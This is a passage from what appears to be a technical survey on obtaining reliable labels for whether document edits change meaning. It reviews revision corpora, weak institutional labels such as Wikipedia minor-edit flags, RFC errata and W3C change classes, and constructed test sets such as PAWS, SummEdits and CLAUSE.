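| IteraTeR, by Du and colleagues | Wikipedia, Wikinews, arXiv abstracts | 4,018 edits labelled by hand | Meaning-changed | 11 crowd workers, then linguists | Kappa 0.36, then 0.50 |
| arXivEdits (2022) | arXiv papers | 13,000 sentence pairs, about 1,000 with intentions | Depends on the intention | Human annotators | – |
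| NewsEdits (2022) | News articles | 40 million sentence pairs | None | Software, for edit actions only | – |
| Re3-Sci, from *Re3* | Peer-reviewed papers | 11,648 sentence edits | Fact/evidence or claim | Six students, three per edit | Alpha 0.78 |

A corpus's size is a poor guide to how much ground truth it contains. NewsEdits records whether a sentence was added, deleted or changed, but not why. The survey's table lists WikiAtomicEdits as having 43 million pairs, human annotation and intention labels. But Faruqui and colleagues sorted only 100 insertions by function, and they gave crowd workers 7,000 edits for a different task.

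In that task, workers saw a sentence and a phrase that an editor had once inserted into it, and had to put the phrase back. In English, individual workers chose the editor's position 66% of the time. Faruqui and colleagues then examined 100 English sentences for which at least one worker had chosen another position and nobody had reported an error. They judged that the change of position kept the truth conditions the same in 49 sentences, caused minor differences or ambiguities in 13, and changed the meaning significantly in 22. In the other 16, a worker had made a mistake.

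One of the significant differences came from a plot summary of *The Simpsons*. The editor had written that "he and Bart" shared a raft with Ned Flanders and "his youngest son, Todd Flanders". A worker attached "his youngest son" to Bart, which changed Bart's place in the family. Both versions use the same words, so a detector that ignores word order would miss the change. The sample includes only cases in which people had already disagreed, so the 22% isn't a base rate for Wikipedia edits.

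In the smaller corpora, annotators agreed less when they had more labels to choose from. Kashefi and colleagues had annotators sort revisions into two coarse categories, surface and content, and into nine finer ones. Kappa fell from 0.71 with two categories to 0.65 with nine for sentences, and from 0.92 to 0.78 for phrases. They suggest that phrases are easier to label because a revised phrase usually has a single purpose, while a revised sentence may have several.

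After training together by coding essays and discussing their disagreements, three annotators distinguished surface changes from content changes with a kappa of 0.92 in a pilot of five essays. That is unusually high for this kind of judgment. Each annotator then coded about a third of the corpus alone. Most of the published labels therefore reflect only one annotator's judgment each, and the pilot is the only evidence that another annotator would have agreed.

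Kashefi and colleagues also introduced a category called "precision" for edits that make a sentence more or less specific, which many schemes don't settle how to classify, and counted it as content. Changing "China" to "mainland China" is one such edit, though it adds only one word and an annotator might easily call it a surface change. Under a truth-conditional rule, it is right to count these edits as content, as it is for other added details.

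In IteraTeR, crowd workers reached a kappa of only 0.36 across six labels. Du and colleagues had linguists relabel the edits to which three workers had each given a different label, and kappa rose to 0.50. Part of that rise was inevitable, since these edits had contributed nothing to observed agreement and relabeling them could only raise it or leave it unchanged. The edits on which two workers had agreed, perhaps wrongly, kept their labels.

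The agreement score of 0.50 may understate how well people can separate material from cosmetic changes. Four of the six labels (fluency, coherence, clarity and style) count as preserving meaning, so disagreements among them don't affect a binary label. When the final label was coherence, about 80% of the disagreements were with clarity or fluency. When it was clarity, about 60% were with coherence or style. Du and colleagues released the individual labels, so anyone who needs the agreement on meaning alone can compute it.

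Collapsing the labels doesn't fix every problem, though. In one abstract from the corpus, a method described as language-independent "has been applied" to Brazilian Portuguese. In the next version, it "is currently customized" for Brazilian Portuguese. The edit is labelled coherence, which makes it cosmetic. A truth-conditional rule would make it material, because researchers can apply a method to Portuguese without customising it, and the new wording weakens the claim that the method is language-independent.

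Du and colleagues also trained a classifier on the human labels and used it to label nearly 197,000 edits. On held-out edits, its precision for the meaning-changed label was 0.44 and its recall was 0.69. The automatic labels may be good enough to train a writing assistant, but they can't serve as ground truth for a detector.

The students who labelled Re3-Sci reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.78, using a scheme with more than two categories. They had 15 hours of training. Their agreement on intentions was poor at first, so they discussed their disagreements and labelled the practice set again. The coordinator met them between batches, and agreement kept improving. Re3-Sci's labels are the best supported of the corpora here, because three people judged each edit and agreement was measured on more than a handful of documents.

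The older Wikipedia corpora are harder to reuse. Daxenberger and Gurevych kept Faigley and Witte's division into surface and text-base changes, which converts easily to cosmetic and material, but the link to their 2013 data no longer works, according to *Making Revisions Understandable*. Yang and colleagues first divided edits into general ones and ones specific to Wikipedia, so a researcher has to decide whether each category is material or cosmetic.

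According to that survey, from September 2026, most datasets still come from Wikipedia, academic writing and student essays. None of the datasets it lists comes from contracts, laws or specifications, and it mentions legal and policy drafting only as a possible future application. It also lists how to evaluate edits with several intentions at once as an open question.

### Privacy policies and treaties

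Researchers have large collections of documents that set rules or make commitments, but haven't labelled which changes in them affect meaning. The largest, built by Amos and colleagues, contains 1,071,488 copies of English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites. It has at most two copies a year for each site, so all the changes a company made within about six months appear as one revision.

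Two researchers independently judged whether 100 of the documents were privacy policies and reached a kappa of 0.93, so this score does not measure agreement about changes.

Amos and colleagues compared the text of successive copies and called an update significant if the similarity was 95% or less, the same threshold Linden and colleagues had used. The median policy in 2019 had 1,522 words, so a company could replace about 75 of them without the update counting as significant. Deleting only the "not" from "we do not sell your data" would not count as significant either. Moving a few long sections could easily count, even if it didn't change what the company may do.

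Linden and colleagues used an automated system to check the policies' content. Averaged over seven GDPR requirements, 15.1% of policies on EU sites improved and 10.3% got worse. These figures help describe the law's effect, but they can't serve as reference labels because the software that produced them is itself a kind of divergence detector.

*ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months and compared their privacy policies clause by clause. It measures "clause churn", the share of clauses that differ substantially from one month to the next, by combining semantic similarity and edit distance. People checked some of the clause boundaries and matches. The study's kappa of 0.78 applies to the design of cookie consent banners, not to the clause comparisons.

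Guo found that alignment errors were concentrated in large template updates and in pages with repeated standard text, and therefore treats the churn figures cautiously. A company that adopts a new template has probably rewritten its commitments too, so the method is least reliable on the updates that may contain the most material edits.

Only one of these collections has labels for whether a difference is relevant. In *Detecting Relevant Differences Between Similar Legal Texts*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) assembled 12,968 pairs of clauses from international investment treaties. They labelled 8,430 pairs as stylistic, 2,096 as relevantly different and 2,442 as irrelevantly different, meaning that the clauses had little to do with each other. No lawyer compared the clauses; experts had sorted the treaties' articles by their place in the document, and software assigned topics based on 702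 keywords. Two very similar clauses counted as stylistic variants if they had the same topics, and as relevantly different if they shared less than a third of their topics.

The rule works for a clause on labour standards that closely resembles one on environmental protection. It would presumably fail for a clause in which "shall" becomes "may", since the topic stays the same. One of Li and colleagues' examples of a stylistic difference is questionable. In the first clause, a state must answer specific questions promptly and provide information "upon request". In the second, "upon request" comes earlier and applies to both duties. This may make no legal difference, because asking a question is already a request, but deciding that requires legal judgment as well as a list of keywords.

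Li and colleagues' best model agreed with the labels on 96% of the test pairs. They had hidden 85% of the keywords to stop models from just learning those, so the result reflects more than keyword matching, but it still measures how well a model can recover topics. The two texts in each pair also come from different treaties, so neither is an edit of the other. Wastl and colleagues used Swiss government pages with human labels for differences in meaning, but those differences are between languages rather than between versions.

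### What people choose to revise

Even perfect extraction yields only the edits that authors made, and authors don't spread these evenly through a paper. *Re3* measured how much edits cluster in particular paragraphs, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread, and found an average of 3.79. A paper would score about that if all its edits fell in one paragraph out of fourteen. Changes to grammar and clarity were more common near the beginning, and changes to facts and claims near the end, so a sample of abstracts and introductions would contain too many cosmetic edits.

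Other people also influence what authors revise. The papers in Re3-Sci had been through peer review, and their authors made some of the edits at a reviewer's request. The students who wrote for ArgRewrite V.2 received expert feedback on their first draft, and most saw labels for their earlier revisions before writing the third. They wrote and revised the essays for the study, so their edits are barely natural. Among the privacy policies that Linden and colleagues studied, more than 45% changed between March and July 2018. A test set from those months would mostly measure how well detectors recognise companies' responses to a single law.

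The share of edits that change meaning varies a lot from corpus to corpus:

| Corpus | Unit | Edits that change meaning, by its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| IteraTeR | Mostly words and phrases | 22% |
| ArgRewrite V.2 | Phrase | 45% |
| ArgRewrite V.2 | Sentence | 58% |
| Re3-Sci | Sentence | About 60% |
| WikiAtomicEdits (sample of 100) | Inserted phrase | 67% |

The Re3-Sci figure is the ratio of the two averages quoted earlier, 11.18% and 18.45%. The WikiAtomicEdits figure is the sum of the shares of insertions that extend a sentence with new information (43%) and those that refine it (24%).

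Faruqui and colleagues collected only insertions and deletions of a single phrase and sampled only the insertions, which usually add information. Their figure therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia editors change meaning three times as often as the writers in IteraTeR, some of whom were also editing Wikipedia. The two figures for ArgRewrite V.2 differ mainly because they count different units, although Kashefi and colleagues also labelled phrases in only about half of the essays. The mix of edits also varies by genre. Using the same labels throughout, Du and colleagues found that changes of meaning were among the most frequent edits to arXiv abstracts, while grammar corrections were especially common in Wikinews articles.

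A document's age also makes a difference. Yang and colleagues found that edits that expand the content matter more early in a Wikipedia article's life, and refinements matter more later. About four-fifths of the edits in IteraTeR come from a document's first revision, so a specification that a company has maintained for years may well have a different mix of edits.

Archives also bias the sample toward popular sites. Amos and colleagues obtained a usable privacy policy for 37% of the archived home pages of the thousand most popular sites, but for less than 10% of those outside the top million. Popular sites also update their policies more often, so they will make up an even larger share of a sample of edits than of a sample of policies.

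The bias extends to individual words. Faruqui and colleagues compared the single words that editors insert into English Wikipedia with the words in Wikipedia as a whole. "Former" made up 34 of every thousand inserted adjectives, against 6 per thousand overall, because people change jobs and articles go out of date. "Not" made up only 35 of every thousand inserted adverbs, against 96 overall, because writers who mean "not" rarely leave it out. A detector that overlooked negation would therefore lose few points on these insertions, even though adding or dropping a "not" would reverse the bank's rule about disclosing balances.

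## Using the labels that editors and institutions have already attached

In some revision histories, the editor or the institution that owns the document has already labelled each change. These labels are free for researchers and often come from people who know the text well. They are weak labels, meaning they are often right but nobody has checked them against the test's labelling standard. How far to trust a label depends on who assigned it, what that person stood to gain, and whether anybody reviewed it.

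### Wikipedia's minor edits and edit summaries

Registered Wikipedia editors can mark a change to an article as minor when they save it. Wikipedia's help page reserves the mark for edits that need no review and could not start a dispute, such as fixing a typo. An edit that affects the article's meaning is not minor, even if it changes only one word. By this definition, the flag is close to a label for cosmetic changes.

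In practice nobody approves the minor-edit flag, and nobody can change it once the edit is saved. People who monitor an article can hide minor edits from their list of recent changes, so an editor who wants a contested change to go unnoticed has a reason to mark it as minor. The help page also allows the flag on reverts of obvious vandalism. If a vandal deletes a section and somebody restores it, the restoration may be flagged as minor even though it adds a whole section, so researchers should remove reverts before using the flag as a label.

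An edit without the flag is unlabeled, because careful editors leave the box empty even when they fix a comma, and people without an account can't tick it. The flag therefore supplies candidates only for the cosmetic class.

Edit summaries, the short comments that editors write when they save, can help find material edits. *Making Revisions Understandable* treats such comments as explicit signals of an editor's intention. It lists three datasets that keep them, ranging from 786,000 pairs of Wikipedia texts to 64 pairs of academic papers. A summary such as "corrected date of battle" suggests a material edit. But one summary covers every change in a save, so "typos" may describe nine spelling corrections and leave out a changed date.

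### Errata in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its technical standards in a numbered series called RFCs. The text of an RFC never changes after publication, so the series keeps a public list of errors, or errata. Each entry normally gives the original and corrected text, so researchers don't have to align versions.

Each report is also classed as technical or editorial. RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* defines a technical erratum as an error in the technical content, and an editorial one as an error of spelling, grammar, punctuation, syntax or formatting that does not affect that content. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched web pages for passages that standards bodies and others had since corrected. It used 2,321 verified errata, 1,247 of them technical. Two of these corrections are tiny but material, like the sixty-minute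 edit. One changes "larger" to "smaller" in a passage on the initial window a connection may start with (the amount of data a computer may send before it hears back). The other replaces the option number 51 with 53.

The person who reports an error chooses its type, and somebody else reviews the report. According to Russo and Mahoney (2026), in *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports*, the staff who produce the RFCs verify editorial reports. For IETF documents, technical reports go to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the standards. Reviewers can correct a wrong type. Reporters have little to gain from choosing the wrong type, though a report labeled technical may get attention sooner. Some may be tempted to use an erratum to fix a flaw in a protocol's design, a change that should go through a new RFC.

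This review makes the types more trustworthy than Wikipedia's flag, but editors can also use a type to route a report to the right reviewer. In an email quoted by Reschke (2022), the RFC Editor said it had set one report to technical because it proposed new text, and asked the IESG to review it. An IESG member could later change the type back to editorial. Reschke remarked that any erratum changes, removes or adds text. Adding text is therefore poor evidence of a technical change, and researchers should use only the type recorded after review.

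The two bodies also define "technical" slightly differently. IESG (2021) expects technical errata to be errors that would probably cause significant misunderstandings and might lead to faulty implementations. A wrong number that every engineer would spot is an error in the technical content, but it might not meet that test. The IESG also expects errors in examples to be mostly editorial. An erratum labeled editorial may therefore change what an example says, and a detector that correctly flags the change as material will be counted as wrong.

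A test built only from verified errata reports is too easy. Under the IESG's guidelines, reviewers verify typos but hold stylistic improvements for a future update. Verified reports would therefore contain many misspellings and few rewordings, which are the harder cosmetic edits, and a detector could score well just by recognising spelling mistakes. Including the held editorial reports would add some rewordings. Held technical reports are less useful, because many describe a clear error for which nobody has agreed on a correction.

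The meaning of a status has also changed over time. Russo and Mahoney report that new guidelines in 2021 moved trivial typos from "held" to "verified" but didn't apply to reports already processed. The RFC Editor warns that an author of the document may have verified errata submitted before November 2007. Researchers who want to separate these periods should use the date of the report. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found 60 erroneous passages in web pages that postdated the report of the error. When it used the date of the last update instead, only 2 remained, mostly because a migration in 2019 had updated many of the records.

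### The W3C's classes of change

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for the web, and its classes of change are the closest institutional match to the conformance rule described earlier. W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) defines five:

| Class | Change | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change to the text, such as a repaired link | Editorial |
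| 2 | No functional effect on how readers interpret the document | Editorial |
| 3 | Other changes that add no feature; may affect conformance | Substantive |
| 4 | New features | Substantive |
| 5 | Changes to the contents of a registry table | Registry |

A newer version of the process took effect in August 2025, and the list of main changes that W3C (2025) published with it doesn't mention the classes.

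The W3C's test for whether a change affects conformance is the two-way rule, except that it also counts edits that clear up an ambiguity about whether a product conforms. Suppose the bank added to its specification that confirming a caller's guess counts as disclosing the balance. Ben already read the clause that way and might call the addition cosmetic, but it belongs in class 3 under the W3C's definition.

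The W3C also excludes a change from class 2 if there is "any doubt or disagreement" about whether it functionally affects interpretation. This should keep class 2 fairly pure, but it puts some harmless edits in class 3. Class 2 is therefore a more reliable label for cosmetic edits than class 3 is for material ones, at least when groups follow the rule.

The working group that maintains a W3C standard classifies its own changes, and it has a reason to avoid calling them substantive. It can publish editorial changes to a finished standard on its own, but substantive ones also need approval from W3C staff and a review by the member organisations. If an outsider proposed the substantive change, the staff also request a patent commitment. OASIS, another standards body, similarly lets drafts with only "Non-Material Changes" skip a further public review, according to its *How to approve a Committee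 Specification or a Committee Note*. Its definition of these changes covers error corrections that neither add nor remove a feature, so a correction from "larger" to "smaller" could be non-material at OASIS and technical at the IETF.

The boundary is uncertain even without such incentives. W3C's *ISSUE-152* describes a case in which a group updated one passage of a specification but overlooked a second, which then contradicted the first. Everybody knew what the group had meant, but its members still debated whether fixing the second passage was editorial or substantive, and according to the record, either could be argued. The fix looks like a changed requirement to someone who only compares the text before and after, but like a corrected mistake to someone who knows what the group intended.

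In March 2025, participants on a W3C mailing list argued about rewriting the examples in an introductory guide to OWL 2, a language for describing concepts and their relations. Nevile (2025) thought the changes were clearly class 2, because they didn't affect how anybody would interpret or implement the standard. Carvalho (2025) answered that the disagreement itself ruled out class 2. One participant asked whether anyone could then change the classification with a single email. Capadisli, who favoured class 2, replied that the doubt has to be about the effect on interpretation, and that he knew of no such doubt. His reading seems closer to the rule's wording, but Carvalho later disputed the effect of examples on interpretation, and the rule doesn't require an objection to be sound.

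Turning these classes into test data takes more work than using errata. When a group moves a document to its next stage, it must list new features and disclose whether it made other substantive changes. It is encouraged, but not required, to describe those other changes, and it may leave out the details of editorial changes. Cosmetic changes are therefore the least documented. Researchers would have to extract the edits themselves and match them to the group's notes, and an edit missing from the notes may be editorial or may be a substantive change that the group didn't describe.

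### Laws revised without changing their substance

Legislatures periodically reorganise old statutes into codes. They renumber the sections, modernise the language and declare that the law stays the same. In Texas, a drafting agency called the Legislative Council prepares these revisions, and by statute it may not alter the "sense, meaning, or effect" of the laws it revises. Its reports set the old and new provisions together and add notes on the words it left out. Researchers can collect the old and new provisions as pairs officially labelled "cosmetic".

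The label makes a long bill easier to pass because legislators don't have to debate the policy again. Drafters have little reason to slip in a change, so most of their errors are probably unintentional. Legislators vote on the result, but few are likely to compare hundreds of pages line by line, so errors are more likely to be found when somebody has money at stake.

In *Fleming Foods of Texas v. Rylander* (1999), Fleming Foods asked the state's comptroller to refund sales tax that it had paid to its vendors, who had passed it on to the state. Under the older law, only those who had paid the state directly could claim a refund. The legislature recodified that law in 1981 and declared that it intended no substantive change, but the new provision allowed claims by "the person who paid the tax", which described Fleming. The comptroller relied on the declaration and argued that the old restriction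 still applied.

The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Fleming. It held that when a code's wording is clear, courts may not use the earlier law to override it, unless the wording contains something like a typographical error. The new wording omitted a restriction on who could act, as the passive edit did. Under two-way conformance, the revision was material as soon as it took effect, because it allowed a claim that the old law barred. The official label stood for about 17 years before the court rejected it.

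Another court might have accepted the label. In *Fourco Glass v. Transmirra Products* (1957), the US Supreme Court presumed that a revision of the federal judicial code had not changed the law unless Congress had clearly expressed an intent to change it. If the Texas court had done the same, the old restriction would probably have survived and the edit would have had no legal effect. The labelling standard for a recodification therefore has to specify whether annotators compare only the texts or predict what a court would do with them. If a detector is given only the two provisions, it can fairly be tested only on comparing the texts.

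*Fleming Foods* shows that a label an institution chose carefully can still be wrong, but not how often this happens. People sue over a revised provision only when the difference matters to them, so undisputed provisions may also be mislabeled without anyone having had reason to notice.

### Versions of model specifications

OpenAI has published dated versions of its Model Spec since May 2024, and researchers can compare them. The announcement of the February 2025 version described the main changes in prose but did not label individual edits as material or cosmetic. Researchers can use it to help find material edits, but they can't treat the edits it omits as cosmetic, because a change from "should" to "must" is material even if the announcement doesn't mention it.

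The summary of the W3C's 2025 process has the same limitation. It describes the largest changes and then mentions "fine-tuning various details" of one procedure without identifying the edits. People will have to label edits until a specification's developer classifies each one and has somebody review the classification.

### Auditing weak labels

Researchers can check the quality of weak labels by having people relabel a random sample from each class under the written rule. These people shouldn't see the original labels, because people who know the official answer are likely to lean towards it.

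Suppose a set contains 900 edits labelled cosmetic and 100 labelled material. Researchers audit 200 of those labelled cosmetic and find that 10 are material. They audit all 100 labelled material and find that 30 are cosmetic.

| | Labelled cosmetic | Labelled material |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in the set | 900 | 100 |
| Error rate in the audit | 5% | 30% |
| Estimated number truly material | 45 | 70 |

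Overall, 7.5% of the labels are wrong, which is enough to substantially lower the measured scores of a perfect detector. Such a detector would flag exactly the 115 truly material edits, but only 70 of those are labeled "material", so its measured precision would be 61% (70/115) and its measured recall 70% (70/100). This effect is hard to see from the overall error rate because most of the edits are cosmetic. With a separate error rate for each class, researchers can see it and estimate how far the labels distort a score.

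The audit sample also limits what researchers can claim. With 10 errors in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 9%, so the cosmetic class could contain 25 to 80 material edits. Even if the sample had no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. If the guidelines or the reviewers changed over time, as they did for RFC errata, each period needs its own sample.

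Auditors should also record why they rejected a label. Some labels are plain mistakes, like a changed date marked as minor. Others are correct under the institution's rule, as when the IETF files an erratum to an example as editorial. The rest may come from faulty extraction, where the label belongs to a different edit. Researchers can fix labels that follow the institution's rule a whole category at a time by changing how they convert them, but they have to find plain mistakes one edit at a time.

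When the weak labels have error rates too high for scoring, they can still guide sampling. In the example, 70% of the edits labelled material are material, against 5% of those labelled cosmetic. If annotators have time for only 200 edits, drawing 100 with each label should give them about 75 material ones, against 23 in a random sample. The annotators' labels then become the reference labels, and the researchers keep the original labels only as a record of how they chose the edits.

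## Constructing edits whose effect on meaning is known

Some of the changes that matter most, such as inserting a "not", are scarce in revision histories. Researchers who need 200 edits to negation for a test set can construct them instead, each with an intended effect on meaning.

A constructed edit can also differ from its source in only one way. If a detector misses a natural edit that changes a date, loosens a duty and moves a comma, it is hard to tell which change caused the error. With constructed edits, researchers can score each type of change separately. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues did this in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), using 150 examples from FactCC, an older collection in which software had planted errors in sentences summarising news articles. On average, the language models they tested caught 56% of the negated sentences but only 39% of the swapped pronouns.

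### Making the edits and matching them

The builder of a test set first chooses a source text and checks it for existing errors. The builder then lists which types of edit should be material under the labelling rule and which should be cosmetic. Software or a language model produces examples of each type, and people check them. The table applies these steps to the bank's clause, with intended labels that follow the two-way conformance rule.

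| Type | Change | Intended label | Words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | delete "not" | Material | 1 |
| Number | "30" to "20" | Material | 1 |
| Named party | "assistant" to "supervisor" | Material | 1 |
| Modal verb | "must" to "should" | Material | 1 |
| Condition | "unless" to "if" | Material | 1 |
| Scope | "account" to "overdrawn" | Material | 1 |
| Synonym | "last" to "past" | Cosmetic | 1 |
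| Format | "30" to "thirty" | Cosmetic | 1 |
| Reordering | move the condition to the front | Cosmetic | 12 |

Rule-based software makes the same change every time but often leaves clumsy sentences, while a language model writes more natural sentences but may change more than intended. In *SummExecEdit* (2024), a language model writes each edit to a summary as an instruction that a program carries out, so only the words named in the instruction change. Such edits can still be hard to detect. The most accurate model in the paper's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

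Material and cosmetic edits also need to match in length and in the amount of changed text. If the material edits change eight words on average and the cosmetic ones change two, a detector can score well just by counting changed words. To prevent this, the builder pairs each material edit with a cosmetic one of the same size, ideally to the same kind of word. For example, the builder pairs changing "30" to "20" with changing "30" to "thirty", so that a detector can't succeed by flagging every edit to a number.

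Some material edits are difficult to match with cosmetic edits of the same length. Deleting the bank's whole "unless" condition removes 12 words, and few cosmetic edits remove that many unless the document repeats itself. The builder can check the matching by testing the finished set with a detector that only counts words. If it does better than guessing, word count is still a shortcut for telling material edits from cosmetic ones.

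### Word swaps in PAWS

In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) set out to remove a shortcut of this kind from tests of paraphrase detection. An existing collection held 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, of which about 1,000 used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A detector trained on this collection could learn that questions with the same words usually mean the same thing, and so treat "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" as equivalent.

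To make pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, software labelled each word in a sentence by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation, and then rearranged words that shared a label. A language model scored how natural each new sentence was, and the software kept the best one if it scored nearly as well as the original. Only about 3% of the source sentences produced a usable swap.

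Zhang, Baldridge and He used machine translation to turn Wikipedia sentences into German and back, producing pairs that share most of their words and keep their meaning. Most word swaps changed the meaning and most back-translations didn't, so a detector might have learned to recognise how a pair was made instead of comparing the meanings. To reduce this risk, they also paired swapped sentences with back-translated versions of the same source, and randomly switched the order of the two sentences in a pair.

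BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 90.5% accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs after training on them, but only 33.5% on the Quora pairs in PAWS. About 31% of the PAWS pairs from Quora are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a detector that labeled every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on the PAWS pairs from Quora to 85.0%.

A simpler model, which represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, improved only from 29.0% to 30.0% with the same extra training. On the Wikipedia pairs it scored 55.8%, the same as a detector that always answers "not a paraphrase". The matching therefore worked well against detectors that mostly ignore word order.

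PAWS doesn't test the opposite shortcut, which is to assume that texts with few words in common differ in meaning. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers that case by seeking paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

### When an edit doesn't have its intended effect

The main weakness of constructed edits is that the label may record an edit's intended effect on meaning rather than its actual effect. PAWS shows how often the two differ, because five people judged each software-generated pair.

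| How the pair was made | Intended relation | Pairs that raters judged as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap, Quora | Different meaning | 67% |
| Word swap, Wikipedia | Different meaning | 88% |
| Back-translation, Wikipedia | Same meaning | 95% |

A swap can easily leave the meaning intact, as exchanging the names in "Anna is married to Ben" does. If the researchers had labelled every Quora swap "different meaning" without asking anyone, a perfect detector would have had a recall of only 67%.

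Zhang, Baldridge and He also built a larger set of 656,000 pairs, labelled only according to the method that produced them. They used this set for preliminary training and kept human labels for their test sets. The preliminary training raised BERT's accuracy on the Wikipedia test pairs from 90.4% to 91.9%. Labels based on how a pair was produced can therefore be useful for training even when they are too unreliable for scoring.

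Edits meant to preserve meaning can also fail to do so, as the audit of rewritten claims in a later section shows. If a builder asks a language model to paraphrase the bank's clause without changing its meaning, the model might produce the "share" edit, which narrows the ban if Ben's reading of the word is right.

### Labelling edits after making them

Laban and colleagues avoided intended labels when they built SummEdits, a test of whether detectors notice factual errors in summaries. They had found many wrong labels in AggreFact, an older collection of summaries written by software. AggreFact labelled 101 summaries consistent with their source documents that GPT-4 judged inconsistent. An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 of them identified a real error, so at least 6% of the sample's labels were wrong. Laban and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to the difficulty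 of the task, since annotators had to read a whole document and then check every statement in the summary.

In SummEdits, an annotator first reads a document and a summary, and discards the summary if it has any flaw. A language model or a person then writes many slightly edited versions of each remaining summary. The same annotator labels every version as consistent with the document, inconsistent with it, or borderline. Because the annotator has already read the document and found the original summary sound, they only have to judge the words that changed. Laban and colleagues estimate that agreement between annotators is about 0.9 and that each example costs a twentieth as much as in earlier collections.

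These labels record whether the document supports the edited summary, which is slightly different from whether the edit is material. An edited summary can be consistent even if it says less than the original. If a summary of the bank's specification mentions an identity check "within the last 30 minutes", deleting that phrase leaves the summary true but less informative, so the edit is consistent under the SummEdits rule but material under a truth-conditional one. In one published example, an edit changed "forced" to "instructed" in a summary about employees having to delete TikTok from their work devices. The annotator labelled the edited summary consistent, although the new wording is arguably weaker.

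SummEdits labels an edit borderline if it makes the summary unclear or if its effect depends on interpretation. It leaves these edits out of the final test because detectors are scored on a choice between consistent and inconsistent. PAWS similarly excludes pairs on which the five raters split three to two. These made up about 12% of the judged Quora swaps and 8% of the Wikipedia ones. In one excluded pair, the first question was why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second reversed the centuries. Three of the five raters thought the meaning had changed.

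Excluding such pairs makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than ordinary use. Many annotators would probably find the "share" and passive edits borderline, so a detector could do well without being tested on them. Builders can keep these edits in a separate group and report the detector's results on it, without treating either answer as correct.

### Contradictions planted in contracts

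CLAUSE, the contract dataset whose labelling guideline appeared earlier, depends more heavily on language models. Roy Choudhury and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to alter real contracts from the CUAD and ContractNLI collections. The model introduced contradictions in five ways: making a term ambiguous, omitting something necessary, using a term inconsistently, breaking the contract's structure, or stating something incompatible.

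The prompts gave the model a role, such as compliance officer or legal editor, and worked examples. For every alteration, the model recorded the old and new text, the location and an explanation. Gemini also screened out weak contradictions by comparing each alteration with retrieved statutes or related clauses.

One legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but the three experts who judged 13,275 of the individual alterations were specialists in language processing, not law. Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe this as 25% of the dataset, although it is more than half of the 23,955 alterations in their published totals.

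The reported agreement is very high, with a kappa of 0.97 to 0.99 for each pair of evaluators. Because the evaluators upheld nearly every alteration, two of them would match about 97% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.97 means they disagreed on fewer than one alteration in 1,000. The screening and the context that evaluators saw probably explain some of this agreement, and lawyers might not agree as often.

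In the simplest test, a model had to determine whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table gives results for direct inconsistencies within CUAD contracts. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about half of the contracts were altered.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unaltered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
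| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 38% | 52% | 44% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 43% | 69% | 53% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 48% | 90% | 63% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% | 52% | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first on CUAD because of its F1 scores, but answering "yes" every time would have produced a higher F1 than any model achieved on those contracts. Three of the four models also flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones. Models with no skill would flag both equally often, so something in the set-up probably made the unaltered contracts look worse. The original contracts may contain real ambiguities and inconsistencies. The checks covered the planted contradictions, so the label "no discrepancy" on an original contract is an assumption.

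The models also did poorly on harder tasks. When they had to name the law that an altered clause violated, they were right less than 14% of the time on average. All four models predate the strongest ones of 2026, and newer models may do much better.

CLAUSE also seems to lack the cosmetic edits that a test of divergence detectors needs. Its contracts are either unaltered or contain planted contradictions, so a detector that received both versions of a contract and flagged any difference could score almost perfectly. A builder adapting CLAUSE would have to add cosmetic rewrites of the same clauses, matched in size to the contradictions.

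### Measuring how much changed

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, test a much cruder kind of change. In their information-sensitivity task, software inserts Lorem Ipsum (meaningless filler text) into a document or removes a continuous stretch of it. The inserted text is 15%, 50% or 100% as long as the document, and the removed text makes up 15%, 50% or 90% of it. A similarity measure scores well if its values fall as this formula predicts, where *p* is the amount inserted or removed as a share of the original length:

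expected similarity = 1 − *p* / (1 + *p*)

When the filler is half as long as the document, the expected similarity is 0.67. A measure's score is 1 minus its average distance from the expected values.

Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, scored highest at 0.905, against 0.794 for the best embedding models. Its formula helps to explain the gap. If a document has *n* distinct words and the filler adds *pn* new ones, the Jaccard similarity is *n* / (*n* + *pn*), or 1 / (1 + *p*), which equals the expected similarity. On insertions, Jaccard similarity is therefore almost correct by definition. On deletions, where the two formulas differ, the embedding model embed-v4.0 averaged slightly higher than Jaccard similarity (0.87 against 0.85).

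The task can show whether a measure tracks the amount of changed text, but a test of material change should reward sensitivity to meaning, even when little text changes. Deleting "not" from the bank's 20-word clause removes 5% of it, so the formula predicts a similarity of 0.95, and a detector that reacted strongly to the lost negation would lose points.

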